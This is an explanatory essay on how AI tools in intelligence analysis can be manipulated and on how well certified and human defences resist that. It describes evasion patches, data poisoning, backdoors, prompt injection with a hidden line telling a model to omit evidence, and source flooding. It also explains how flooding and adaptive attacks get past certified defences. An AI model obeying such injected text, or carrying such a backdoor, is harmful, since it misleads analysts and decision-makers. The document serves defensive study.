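# Defences against adversarial manipulation of AI in intelligence analysis

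## How AI is used in intelligence analysis and how it can be manipulated

Intelligence analysis turns collected material, such as satellite images, intercepted messages, agents' reports and news, into judgements that a government can act on. Agencies increasingly use artificial intelligence to sort, translate, search and summarise this material, find objects in images, and write drafts. All of these systems depend on data that an opponent may be able to influence. Adversarial manipulation is the deliberate alteration of what an AI system learns from or reads, so that its output misleads the user. An opponent can do this without breaking into an agency's network. For example, a navy can paint its decks to confuse a ship detector, or a ministry can publish false shipping notices for a search tool to find.

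Defenders can build models that give the right answer even after someone has tampered with the input. They can also open models and sources to inspection, so that wrong answers are easier to spot, or prepare the people who check the output. Opinions on how well these defences work depend a good deal on what evidence one accepts, from mathematical proof to the testimony of working analysts.

### From source to assessment

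In the essay *ai and expertise*, a counterintelligence analyst writing under the pen name Martin describes intelligence as a delegation, in which decision-makers hand the work of observing and making sense of things to an intelligence service. AI adds a further delegation inside the service. Software now does some of the sense-making at several points in the analytic pipeline, which runs from collected material through AI tools and analysts to a finished assessment.

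Agencies use AI early in the analysis process to sort material, because they collect far more than people can read. Eric Miller, who advises the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) on open-source material, spoke of sifting tens of thousands or tens of millions of pieces of data, according to the trade publication ExecutiveBiz. He also wants to automate the release of the resulting reports. The practice predates chatbots. Operation Sable Spear, a 2019 investigation of fentanyl trafficking from China, used AI to identify companies and people in unclassified data.

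For imagery, the equivalent step is object detection. A detector draws a box around each object it recognises (a ship, an aircraft, a vehicle) and attaches a label and a confidence score, so an analyst can look at a few hundred boxes instead of every square kilometre. Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone video, is the best-known American example. Translation is another routine use. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, citing Politico, reports that the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) included translation among its recent AI projects.

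Later in the process, language models search and summarise material. Many such tools use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search component fetches documents that match the question and adds them to the model's input, and the model answers from them. Osiris, a generative system that the CIA built, summarises open-source material and is in use across the 18 US intelligence agencies. ChatDIA, a large language model, runs on the top-secret network that the defence and intelligence agencies share. The evidence for both systems comes second-hand from ExecutiveBiz, which relies on a 2025 white paper by a former CIA deputy director for Osiris and on Federal News Network for ChatDIA. ExecutiveBiz does not describe how either system selects documents.

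Drafting is the newest use of AI in analysis and has the firmest public record, because a named official described it in a speech. In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said the agency would put AI "coworkers" into its analytic platforms to help draft key judgements, edit for clarity, compare drafts with tradecraft standards and flag trends, as Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) reported. He promised that the software would not do analysts' thinking for them, and he expected officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

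Accounts of Ellis's speech differ on important details. Government Executive reports that the CIA ran more than 300 AI projects in the previous year, while The Decoder says it tested 300, so the figure does not reliably show how many tools analysts rely on daily. Ellis also disclosed that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) says no humans were involved and gives a two-year timetable for the AI coworkers; Government Executive makes weaker claims on both points. Nobody has said publicly what the report was about or who checked it.

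The CIA is adopting AI despite the risks. Its director, John Ratcliffe, said in June 2026 that the agency could not wait for a risk-free approach to new technology, because none exists (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*). If he is right, an agency needs to know which risks each defence removes and which remain.

Suppose an analyst asks whether a foreign port is preparing a naval deployment. The system retrieves ten documents (local news, shipping notices and translated posts) and a recent satellite image, in which a detector counts the warships and supply vessels at the quay. A language model uses the documents and the count to draft a paragraph with a judgement, which the analyst reviews. The opponent is loading ships and wants the answer to be "no", though in another case it might be bluffing and want a "yes". It may have planted some of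 the documents, and may also have staged the scene in the image.

### Where each attack strikes

The usual vocabulary for these attacks comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy whose current version the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2025. It separates predictive systems, which assign labels or numbers, from generative ones, which produce text or images, and classifies each attack by the stage at which it happens and by what the attacker wants, controls and knows. Under this taxonomy, misleading an analyst is an integrity violation, in which the system keeps running but its output serves the attacker's purpose. Shutting a system down and stealing its data are classified as separate goals.

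**Evasion** alters an input at the time of use so that a trained model gets it wrong. In the laboratory, the attacker has a copy of the model and calculates which small change to the pixels pushes the output furthest towards a wrong label. The picture can look unchanged to a person. Physical attacks must work despite changes in distance, angle and lighting and the limits of the camera. Object detectors are harder targets than plain classifiers because the attacker must spoil many candidate boxes at different scales. Researchers have nevertheless overcome these difficulties. Vassilev and colleagues cite printed spectacle frames that defeated face recognition and black and white stickers that defeated a road-sign classifier. The form that suits a port is the adversarial patch, a printed or digital pattern confined to one area of an image. A printed patch could lie on a deck or a warehouse roof.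 Evasion can also target the sorting model, and the damage there may be worse because an item that model discards never reaches anyone who might question it.

**Poisoning** happens earlier, when an attacker plants material in the data a model learns from, and the errors appear later. A crude attack lowers the model's performance overall, and ordinary accuracy figures usually reveal it. A targeted attack changes the output only for a few chosen cases, so a ship detector could pass its acceptance tests and still miss one class of landing ship. Vassilev and colleagues call targeted poisoning notoriously hard to defend against. The attacker does not always need to control the labels on the training examples. Access to the data is also easier than it sounds, because developers gather it from the open web on a vast scale. Some public datasets are only lists of web addresses, and a few of those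 addresses may have lapsed, which would let a new owner take them over and change the content.

A **backdoor**, or trojan, is hidden behaviour built into a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The attacker must first insert the behaviour, through poisoned data, altered code or a tampered model offered for download, and later present the trigger. Experimenters have trained image models to mislabel images that contain a small patch or an everyday object such as a pair of sunglasses. Further training does not reliably remove the behaviour, and some backdoors have survived both a user's own fine-tuning and additional safety training. An agency that adapts an outside model to analyse port imagery could therefore inherit a backdoor. This concern motivated TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme that ran blind trials of backdoor detectors.

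**Prompt injection** is text inside a document or web page that a language model treats as an instruction. It works because the model receives instructions and source material as one stream of text, with no separate channel for each. Vassilev and colleagues compare this with SQL injection, a flaw that has affected databases for decades. One of the ten documents about the port could contain a line, invisible on the page, that tells the model to leave out any report of loading. Researchers have used this kind of attack to make systems summarise sources wrongly, repeat information chosen by the attacker and suppress particular sources. It mainly affects retrieval and summary, but translation and drafting are also vulnerable when they use a language model.

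NIST's categories fit less well when a planted document contains no instruction and only states something false. Vassilev and colleagues use the term "poisoning attacks" only for attacks at the training stage. They classify corrupting a collection that a model searches as indirect prompt injection, although they also call it "knowledge base poisoning". The difference between false statements and hidden instructions matters to defenders because a filter that looks for hidden commands will find none in a false shipping notice. Planting false documents is better classed as poisoning, whether they are in training data or in a collection that a model searches.

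**Source flooding**, also called LLM grooming, needs the fewest resources of these methods and has no separate entry in the taxonomy. The attacker publishes false material in bulk so that models train on it or retrieve it. The attacker needs no knowledge of the target system, and the method works on two stages at once. The usual example is Portal Kombat, a network of websites that republishes pro-Russian material. If an attacker used flooding in the port case, six of the ten documents would agree because the same author wrote them.

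Deception can also enter before any of these stages. Mulligan (2026), in *Espionage in Our AI Future*, argues that human sources may already be using language models to invent intelligence. A fabricator could give a locally run model the names, organisational structures and past reporting he knows, and get back plausible stories for his next meeting, with forged photographs and documents to support them. Mulligan, a RAND researcher and former CIA case officer, presents expectations and recommendations and does not count actual cases. Hardening the agency's own models would not help against this kind of deception, because a model that faithfully summarises a fabricated report is working correctly.

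Outsiders mostly cannot see how much of this manipulation opponents have actually tried against intelligence analysis. In an opinion article for The Cipher Brief, a former leader of the CIA's digital transformation warned that subtly manipulated systems could overlook critical patterns or produce misleading conclusions, and that agencies would struggle to notice. The article's examples are hypothetical, such as a reconnaissance drone that mistakes patterned military vehicles for civilian infrastructure. Because it comes from someone with inside experience, the warning is good evidence that agencies are concerned, though only weak evidence of how often such manipulation happens.

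### Threat models and measures

Whether a defence works depends on the threat model, which states what the attacker knows, can change and wants. A threat model for the port might state that the opposing navy knows foreign agencies use commercial ship detectors and web search, that it can repaint decks, move decoys and publish web pages but cannot alter the satellite or the agency's own files, and that it wants the answer to be "no deployment". A defence that works under this threat model may fail if the navy can also tamper with the detector before the agency buys it.

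Test results depend heavily on how much the attacker knows. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish *white-box* attacks, in which the attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and architecture, from *black-box* attacks, in which the attacker can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. *Gray-box* attacks lie in between. Keeping models on a top-secret network can stop an opponent from querying them, but this gives only limited protection because attacks often transfer between models. An attacker can train a substitute model or download a public one, work out an attack on it at leisure, and use the result against a target they have never seen. The more an agency relies on commercial or openly available models, the better the opponent's substitute is likely to be.

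Real attackers may use simpler methods. In one study that Vassilev and colleagues describe, researchers reviewed 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images instead of using the optimisation methods common in the research literature. Testing only against sophisticated attacks can therefore miss the simpler ones that are more likely in practice.

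Adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence they face, are a harder test than standard attacks. Researchers have published many defences against evasion that beat the standard attacks of the day but failed against attacks designed specifically for them. One team got past ten methods for detecting altered inputs, and another circumvented 13 published defences. Vassilev and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a defence also try seriously to break it, though they concede that this is difficult and slow, which is why many evaluations fall short. Success against non-adaptive attacks is close to worthless as evidence that a defence would withstand a state opponent with time and money.

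Three numbers recur in the test results. *Attack success rate* is the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the intended output. Where a system retrieves documents, the attacker must win twice, since the search has to pick up the planted page and the page then has to change the answer:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{retrieved}) \times P(\text{answer changes} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

In a hypothetical example, if a false shipping notice has a 60% chance of being among the ten documents and a 50% chance of changing the answer once it is there, the attack succeeds 30% of the time. An experimenter who places the notice among the ten by hand measures only the 50% chance.

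*Robust accuracy* is the share of test cases that a model still gets right under attack. For $n$ test images $x_i$ with true labels $y_i$, a model $f$ and a set $S$ of permitted alterations $\delta$,

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\,\min_{\delta \in S}\,\mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\right]$$

An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the model labels it correctly under every alteration in $S$. Testers usually cannot try them all, so they run the best attacks they have, and the published figure is an upper bound that a better attack could lower. It should be reported alongside the accuracy on unaltered images. If a model labels 90% of unaltered ship images correctly and an attack makes it mislabel 40% of those, its measured robust accuracy is 54%. Hardening the model would raise that figure but would often lower its accuracy on unaltered images, a trade-off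 that Vassilev and colleagues regard as inherent in current methods.

*ROC-AUC* is used to evaluate tools that look for manipulation, such as backdoor detectors. These tools give each case a suspicion score, and someone has to choose the threshold at which to raise an alarm. A lower threshold catches more bad cases but also flags more good ones. The ROC curve plots the share of bad cases caught against the share of good cases wrongly flagged at every threshold, and the AUC is the area under this curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one (counting ties as half), so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

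A detector with a high AUC can still produce mostly false alarms, because planted material is probably rare. Suppose a detector catches 90% of planted documents and wrongly flags 5% of genuine ones. If 10 of 10,000 documents are planted, it will catch nine of them and wrongly flag about 500 others. Fewer than two in a hundred alarms will be real, and an analyst who has checked a few dozen will be inclined to ignore the rest.

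Comparing such numbers across papers is risky. Vassilev and colleagues say that the field lacks reliable benchmarks and that researchers work from different assumptions, which makes their results "routinely incomparable".

### The three families of defence and the evidence for them

Robustness means that a model's output stays correct under attack. A robust detector would count the ships in the port despite the patch, and a robust language model would treat the hidden line as text rather than as an instruction. Methods include adversarial training (training a model on attacked examples to resist them), cleaning the training data, and restricting what a model may do after it has read untrusted documents. Certified robustness adds a mathematical guarantee that a stated set of alterations cannot change an output. Robustness does not ensure that the source material is true, so a model that ignores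 every hidden instruction will still accurately summarise a convincing but false document.

Explainability and transparency make errors visible to someone who can then act on them. Explainability covers methods that show which inputs or internal features led to an output, such as a heat map over a satellite image or a list of the three documents that most influenced a judgement. Transparency means disclosing how developers built a system, what data they used, and where its material came from. It includes provenance records, which are verifiable accounts of an item's origin and later changes. Neither corrects an error by itself, because the analyst still has to look at the information and recognise what is wrong. The analyst may even trust a planted document more because it comes with a neat citation. Attackers can also use the same tools. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study in which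 researchers used explainability techniques to design small triggers for poisoning malware classifiers.

Human measures are meant to catch the error before it reaches an assessment. They include training, a second reader, the analytic standards that US agencies apply to finished work, and structured analytic techniques, which are set procedures for exposing weak reasoning. The main obstacle is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should prompt doubt. Human checking also conflicts with the reason for adopting AI, since an agency that uses a model to sift ten million items cannot have people reread them. AI could do some of the checking, as in Ellis's plan to compare drafts with tradecraft standards, but the checker and the model it checks may fail on the same input, a problem that Vassilev and colleagues raise about language models that screen other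 models for attacks.

Different kinds of evidence for these defences support different claims. A proof covers every alteration in its stated set, including those nobody has thought of, but none outside it. A controlled test, in which the experimenter knows the truth, shows how often particular attacks beat a particular defence, but a cleverer attack may later do better. A blind trial, in which the organisers withhold the answers, prevents developers from tuning their tool to the test, but the organisers still have to guess what a real opponent would do. Experiments with people can show whether an explanation or a warning changes someone's judgement, but the results may not carry over to trained analysts working to a deadline. Reports from practitioners establish what agencies require and what analysts believe they do, but this may be poor evidence of whether those practices work. Only field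 observation shows attempts by real opponents, and it records only those that somebody noticed.

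## What can be proved about robustness

A robustness proof covers a fixed list of things the attacker may do, such as changing an image's pixels by up to a certain amount or replacing up to two of ten documents. If the proof is valid, no attack that stays within the list can succeed, even an adaptive one, so an opponent has to do something the list leaves out. How useful the proof is to an intelligence agency therefore depends on how closely the list matches what a real opponent can do, and the match is often poor.

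These proofs also show only that a model's answer is stable, not that it is correct. A model that wrongly labels a warship as a ferry may do so under every permitted alteration. Researchers therefore usually report *certified accuracy*, the share of test cases that a model gets right and for which no permitted alteration can change the answer.

### Small changes across a whole image

Randomized smoothing turns an ordinary image classifier into one with a robustness guarantee. Other researchers had already proposed the method with looser bounds. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the tightest bound possible for Gaussian noise.

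Suppose a classifier $f$ labels a small image $x$ as "warship" or "merchant ship". The defender makes many copies of the image, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value in each copy, and runs $f$ on all of them. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the most common label:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_{c}\;P\left(f(x+\varepsilon)=c\right),\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

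If $f$ gives the winning label to a share $p$ of the noisy copies, and $p$ is more than half, then no alteration smaller than $R$ can change the label:

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point on a standard bell curve with a share $p$ of the area under the curve to its left. The size of an alteration is its Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. With $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.9$, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is about 1.28, so $R$ is about 0.64.

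The formula holds because an alteration $\delta$ shifts the cloud of noisy copies, and the shifted cloud still overlaps the old one. Cohen and colleagues showed that the shift most reduces the winning label's share when the classifier's boundary between the two labels is flat and at right angles to $\delta$. For that classifier, the share falls from $p$ to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\lVert\delta\rVert/\sigma)$. In the example, a shift of 0.64 reduces the share from 90% to 50%. Any other classifier that started at 90% would lose no more than this, so the defender doesn't need to know how the network works internally.

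Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a neural network, so the defender estimates it. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies of each image to guess the winning label and 100,000 more to find a lower bound on $p$. They accepted a 0.1% chance that the certificate was wrong. This took 110 seconds per image on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. At that speed, 10,000 ship-sized crops from a satellite pass would take almost 13 days. Labelling an image without a certificate took only 100 copies and 0.15 seconds.

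The smoothed classifiers had a certified accuracy of 49% on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. Their accuracy on unaltered images fell from 67% to 57% to 44% across the same radii, because larger radii need heavier noise, which hides detail. These radii are small, since an alteration of size 1.0 could change only 100 pixel values by 25 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, or 1,000 by 8.

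Still, an agency can use the certificate without a clean copy of the image for comparison. An analyst who receives an image does not know whether someone has already altered it. If the label is constant within $R$ of the received image, the original would have had the same label, as long as the opponent's change was smaller than $R$.

### Patches

A printed patch is a very different kind of change. Suppose it covers 20 by 20 pixels, each with three colour values between 0 and 1, and changes every value by 0.5. Its size is

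$$\sqrt{20\times 20\times 3\times 0.5^2}=\sqrt{300}\approx 17.3$$

That is 27 times the radius in the example, although the patch covers less than 1% of an image of 224 by 224 pixels. Noise heavy enough to certify a radius of 17.3 would hide any ship in the image. With 100,000 copies, the largest certifiable radius is a little under $4\sigma$, even if every copy receives the same label, so $\sigma$ would have to be about 4.5 on pixel values that only run from 0 to 1. The guarantee therefore does not apply to the patch, though this does not show that the patch would fool the classifier.

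Patch-specific certificates assume a more suitable set of attacks, in which the attacker may change the pixels in any way but only inside one region of limited size. *PatchCleanser* (2021) introduced a method that works with any image classifier and uses two rounds of masking. The defender chooses a set of masks such that at least one completely hides the patch wherever it lies, a condition that *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) sets out formally. The classifier then labels the image once under each mask. If all the labels agree, the defender accepts the answer. If they don't, the defender takes each masked copy whose label differs from the majority and adds every possible second mask in turn. The defender accepts a minority label only if it stays the same under all of the second masks.

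An image is certified if the classifier labels its clean version correctly under every pair of masks. When a patch is present, the copy in which the first mask hides it will then keep the correct label wherever the second mask is placed. If the first mask leaves the patch visible and the classifier gives a wrong label, that label will change when the second mask hides the patch.

*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) reports that the method reached 62.1% certified accuracy on ImageNet against a square patch covering 2% of the pixels anywhere in the picture, and 83.9% accuracy on clean images. In a 224-by-224 image, 2% is a square about 32 pixels wide, so the guarantee also covers the 20-pixel patch. Smoothing can offer only much weaker protection against the same attack.

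The guarantee holds only up to the patch size and number of patches that the defender chose in advance, and the navy may exceed either limit. A disruptive pattern painted along the whole deck, for example, would fall outside the guarantee. The certificate also requires the classifier to recognise a ship with two blocks of the picture missing, which is hard when the ship is only a few dozen pixels long. These results apply to classifying images, whereas an object detector also has to find the ship. Adversarial training, the main alternative, comes with no certificate, so the defender can only judge how well it works by testing it.

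### Planted training data

The basic defence against poisoning is to limit how many models any one training example can affect. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) split the training set into parts with a hash function, a fixed rule that assigns each example to a part based only on its content. For images, they used the sum of the pixel values. They then trained one model on each part and combined the models' predictions by vote. A planted example lands in only one part, so it can corrupt at most one model.

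Turning one vote from the winner to the runner-up narrows the gap by two. If the winning label has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up $n_2$, the result is therefore safe against roughly

$$\left\lfloor\frac{n_1-n_2}{2}\right\rfloor$$

insertions or deletions, with a small correction for ties. Suppose ten models vote 8–2 for "warship". Two planted examples can at worst make it 6–4, and the label stands. A third could make it 5–5, where the answer depends on the tie-breaking rule. Replacing a training example counts as two changes, because it removes one item and adds another, possibly in different parts.

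The amount of poisoned data the method tolerates varies greatly with the task. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, Levine and Feizi used 50 models and certified half of the test images against nine insertions or deletions, about 0.02% of the 50,000 training images. Accuracy on clean data was 70%. Using 250 models gave more votes but left only 200 training images for each model, and accuracy fell to 56% and the median guarantee to five. Handwritten digits are much easier to learn from few examples, and 1,200 models reached 96% accuracy with a median guarantee of 448. Labelled images of foreign warships are scarce and varied, so a ship classifier would probably behave more like the CIFAR-10 models.

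The guarantee is much stronger if the attacker can change only labels, because every model can then learn from all the images and only the labels need to be divided among them. With 1,000 models, half of the CIFAR-10 test images were safe against 392 changed labels, at 89% clean accuracy. An agency that takes its own satellite images but pays a contractor to label them might reasonably assume that an attacker could change only the labels.

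Later researchers have improved the method without removing its central trade-off. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by reusing each example in several models. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that partition and vote is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided the individual models learn as efficiently as possible. If this unproved conjecture is right, major gains will have to come from models that need fewer examples rather than from better voting methods.

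Partition and vote also covers backdoors, as *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out, but only if the attacker needs poisoned training data to make the trigger work. It does not cover a supplier who tampers with the finished model. An agency also cannot partition the training data of a commercial language model that somebody else has already trained.

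### Planted documents

The same reasoning applies to documents that a language model retrieves. An ordinary RAG system puts all ten documents about the port into one input, so a single planted document can influence how the model treats the other nine. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, in which the model answers the question separately from each document, or each small group of documents, and the system then combines the answers. A hidden instruction or a false statement can spoil only the answer from its own document or group.

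For a yes-or-no question, the answers are combined by a simple vote. Suppose eight documents indicate that the port is preparing a deployment and two indicate that it is not. If an attacker replaces two of the eight, the vote becomes 6–4 and the answer does not change. If the attacker replaces three, the vote is tied at 5–5 and the answer is no longer guaranteed. Xiang and colleagues check this by counting only the untouched documents and testing whether the lead is greater than the number of planted ones. With two planted documents, the untouched vote is 6–2, and the lead of four exceeds two. With three, the untouched vote is 5–2, and the lead of three only equals the number planted, so the test fails.

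Written answers are harder to count, because "loading has begun" and "the ships are taking on stores" may mean the same thing. One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from each separate answer, keeps those that appear often enough, and has the model write a final answer from these alone. With ten usable answers, the paper's settings for short questions required a keyword to appear in at least two, so a name that came only from one planted document would drop out. Another version adds up the probabilities that the separate runs assign to each possible next word, so no single document can add more than 1 to any word's total.

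Xiang and colleagues tested the method with one corrupted passage in ten. Certified accuracy was 69–71% on multiple-choice questions but only 26–38% on questions with short written answers. Accuracy was much higher against two actual attacks. In a typical comparison on short-answer questions, the keyword version answered 72% correctly under prompt injection, while its certified accuracy was 38%. The true worst case lies between those figures, because the certificate can underestimate accuracy and stronger attacks may exist. The experiments used 100 questions per question-answering dataset and language models that are now old and small. The method took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as ordinary RAG.

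Certified accuracy here describes performance on a test set. Computing it requires clean documents and the right answer, and an analyst with a live question has neither. The guarantee also depends on how many documents are useful. If only three of the ten mention the port's activity and the rest yield "I don't know", three planted documents are enough for a tie.

Voting has another drawback, which matters more in intelligence analysis than in web search. To protect against a single deceptive source, the keyword filter drops anything that only one document supports. But sometimes a single well-placed source is right while the others repeat the official line, and the filter then discards the accurate information.

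Two later methods also rely on a trustworthy majority but define it differently. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) has the model answer from each document separately, uses another model to find answers that contradict each other, and keeps the largest set of documents without a contradiction, breaking ties in favour of higher-ranked documents. With a perfect contradiction checker, this recovers exactly the honest documents whenever fewer than half are corrupt. With an imperfect one, the theorem guarantees a high probability of success only if at most a fifth of the documents are corrupt and the number of documents is large enough.

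The checker's error rate is a weak point. With ten documents, two of them corrupt, the theorem requires the checker to find false contradictions in fewer than about 6% of pairs of honest answers. The checker that Shen and colleagues chose is wrong about 9% of the time on a standard test and 30% of the time on a deliberately difficult one. These tests do not measure exactly the error rate that the theorem limits, but they suggest that the theorem's conditions may not hold for a typical ten-document search.

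In *PRA-RAG*, Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) use embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. They form every possible group of a certain size from the retrieved texts, find the smallest region containing more than half of these groups, and build the model's input from the group at its centre. They prove a limit on how far poisoned texts can move this centre. In one experiment with 20% of the retrieved texts poisoned, they report 71% accuracy and a 1% attack success rate.

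Tan and colleagues require clean groups to outnumber the rest. Ten texts form 120 groups of three, of which 84 are clean if one text is poisoned, but only 56 if two are, so two poisoned texts are enough to break the requirement. Their argument that the centre stays with the clean texts also relies on clean and poisoned texts being far enough apart, although they say earlier that they do not strictly assume this. Limiting the distance between embeddings does not limit error, because "the fleet is loading" and "the fleet is not loading" can have similar embeddings.

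All these methods need a limit on the number of planted documents, and source flooding is an attempt to exceed it. If the opponent wrote six of the ten documents, the false answer wins the vote 6–4 and the system reports it as if it were the consensus. Xiang and colleagues found that certified accuracy fell to zero when five of ten passages were corrupt, as their theory predicts. Shen and colleagues call a robust and accurate defence fundamentally impossible unless corruption is limited. They argue that the limit is realistic for web search because search companies have spent decades making their top results hard to manipulate. That is plausible for a popular question about cars, but an opponent would have far less competition on a question about an obscure foreign port, where a few dozen pages may exist in total.

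Flooding can make the defence worse than no defence. If six of ten documents are planted and agree with each other, a filter that keeps the largest consistent set would pass those six to the model and discard the four genuine ones. A system without the filter would give the model all ten.

Counting origins instead of documents would work better. If the agency could recognise that one publisher produced all six, it could group them and give the group one vote, and the honest version would win 4–1. The proof would then hold again, but only if the agency had judged the common origin correctly, which the proof itself cannot establish.

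### Separating instructions from data

A different kind of guarantee is possible against prompt injection, because a hidden instruction is harmful mainly when the system can act on it. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduced CaMeL, a protective layer of conventional software around the language model, designed on the assumption that the model will sometimes be fooled.

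Suppose an analyst asks the system to find recent reports on the port, summarise them and send the summary to the naval desk. One model sees only this request and writes a short program for these three steps. Another model reads the documents, but it has no tools and can only return text or data to the program. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where every piece of data came from, and checks the data against security rules before each action. A rule might forbid sending anything to an address that came from a retrieved document.

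The analyst's request fixes the sequence of actions before the system opens any document. A hidden instruction to forward the file elsewhere cannot add a step to the program, however persuasive the wording. This holds for any number of hostile documents, so flooding does not weaken the guarantee. The guarantee does depend on suitable rules and an interpreter without bugs.

CaMeL's guarantee moderately reduces the number of tasks completed. According to the revised paper, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks on AgentDojo, a set of test tasks in which a model uses tools such as email and banking, compared with 84% for an unprotected system. (The figure for CaMeL in the first version was 67%.) Some tasks do not suit a plan made in advance, for example when the next step depends on a document's contents.

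However, the guarantee covers actions and the flow of data, not the content of a summary. A hidden line could still instruct the reading model to write that no loading has taken place. The program would search, summarise and send the result to the right desk, as the analyst asked, but the summary would be false. Debenedetti and colleagues explicitly exclude such attacks. This may be a minor gap for an email assistant, but in intelligence analysis the summary is the product. CaMeL would be more useful for keeping an AI agent from leaking files than for keeping a judgement correct.

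### Attacks on a person and a model together

These proofs leave out the analyst, who may accept or reject a wrong output. *Position* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2025), a paper on human factors in attacks on AI, models a person and an AI system that handle a series of $n$ tasks together. The attacker chooses which tasks to attack to maximise the average error of the final decisions.

The central variable is reliance, which stands for how ready the person is to accept the AI's answer. For task $i$,

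$$r_i=\gamma D_i+(1-\gamma)I_i,\qquad r^*_{i+1}=\alpha r^*_i+(1-\alpha)r_{i+1}$$

$D_i$ is how well the AI seems to have performed recently. $I_i$ covers the person's confidence in their own judgement, the risk and complexity of the task, and time pressure. The weight $\gamma$ sets the balance between $D_i$ and $I_i$. The smoothed value $r^*$ includes earlier experience, and a larger $\alpha$ makes that experience count for longer. In the simplified version that Fan and colleagues analyse, the person accepts the AI's answer if $r^*$ is at or above a threshold $\hat r$ and otherwise decides alone.

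Suppose a hypothetical analyst has a short memory ($\alpha=0.2$), a threshold of 0.7 and an initial reliance of 0.8, and that only the AI's performance affects reliance. One visibly bad answer, scored 0.2, lowers reliance to 0.32, and the analyst takes over. One good answer, scored 0.9, then raises it to 0.78, and control returns to the AI.

The attacker therefore has to think about timing. Suppose the AI is wrong 20% of the time without an attack and always wrong when attacked, while the person is wrong 10% of the time. An attack on the last of ten tasks gives an average error of 28%, because the person trusts the AI throughout. An attack on the first task destroys that trust, and if it does not return, the average error is 19%. That is slightly below the 20% expected with no attack, because the person now relies on their own judgement, which is more accurate than the AI's. In Fan and colleagues'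 simulation, two attacks in ten tasks did the most damage, and more frequent attacks gained little or even backfired.

A tool's good record is therefore weak evidence that its next answer is safe. An opponent that cares about one deployment has good reason to leave the ship detector alone until that week. The level of checking should depend on the stakes of the question, with some random checks even when the tool is doing well, so that the opponent cannot predict which answers will go unchecked. In the simulations, a higher threshold made the pair more robust, and the person's accuracy had more influence than the AI's, so an agency whose analysts lost the skill of reading images unaided would lose much of its protection.

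The model is useful for thinking about the timing of attacks, but it is not evidence of how analysts behave. Its results come from a simulation that uses a long memory ($\alpha=0.8$), whereas the mathematical analysis assumes a short one. Fan and colleagues assume that an attack never fools the person directly and that human and AI errors are independent, but a well-made false document could fool both the person and the AI. In the model, reliance falls because the person soon notices a bad answer. Intelligence analysts may wait months to learn whether a judgement was right, if they ever do, so an attacker might not need to ration its attacks.

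### Layers and alarms

The assumption of independence also matters whenever an agency relies on several layers of defence. Suppose a filter misses 10% of planted documents and an analyst misses 50% of those they see. The share that gets past both is

$$P(\text{both miss})=P(\text{filter misses})\times P(\text{analyst misses}\mid\text{filter misses})$$

If a filter misses 10% of manipulated documents, an analyst misses 50%, and their errors are independent, then 0.10 × 0.50, or 5%, get past both. But the documents that get past the filter may be the well-written ones with plausible details, which are also the most likely to convince a person. If the analyst misses all of these, 10% get through and the analyst has added nothing, even though the analyst's overall miss rate is still 50%. The figure could also be below 5%, if the analyst happens to be better than average at catching what the filter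 misses. An opponent who can test documents against a similar filter and a few human readers will look for the ones that fool both. To measure what analysts contribute, an agency would have to test them on documents that its filter missed, because their miss rate on those documents may differ from their average.

False alarms set a further limit. Let $\pi$ be the share of items that an opponent has planted, $t$ the share of planted items that a detector catches and $f$ the share of genuine items that it wrongly flags. The share of alarms that are real is

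$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t+(1-\pi)f}$$

For the detector in the earlier example (90% recall, 5% false alarms, one planted item in 1,000), only 1.8% of alarms would be real. Catching every planted item would raise that share only to 2%. To make half the alarms real, the agency would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.09%.

Running a second detector of the same quality on the flagged items would raise the share of alarms that are real to about 25%, but the pair would miss 19% of planted items instead of 10%. This calculation also assumes that the detectors' errors are independent. Two detectors trained on the same examples will tend to flag the same innocent documents, so the second would remove few of the false alarms.

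## Tests of image-recognition defences on overhead imagery

Few researchers have tested how well detectors without a certificate resist attacks on overhead imagery. Most of their experiments are digital, meaning the attacker edits the image file. Outdoor tests with printed patterns are rarer, and their results seem at first to contradict each other.

### Adversarial training

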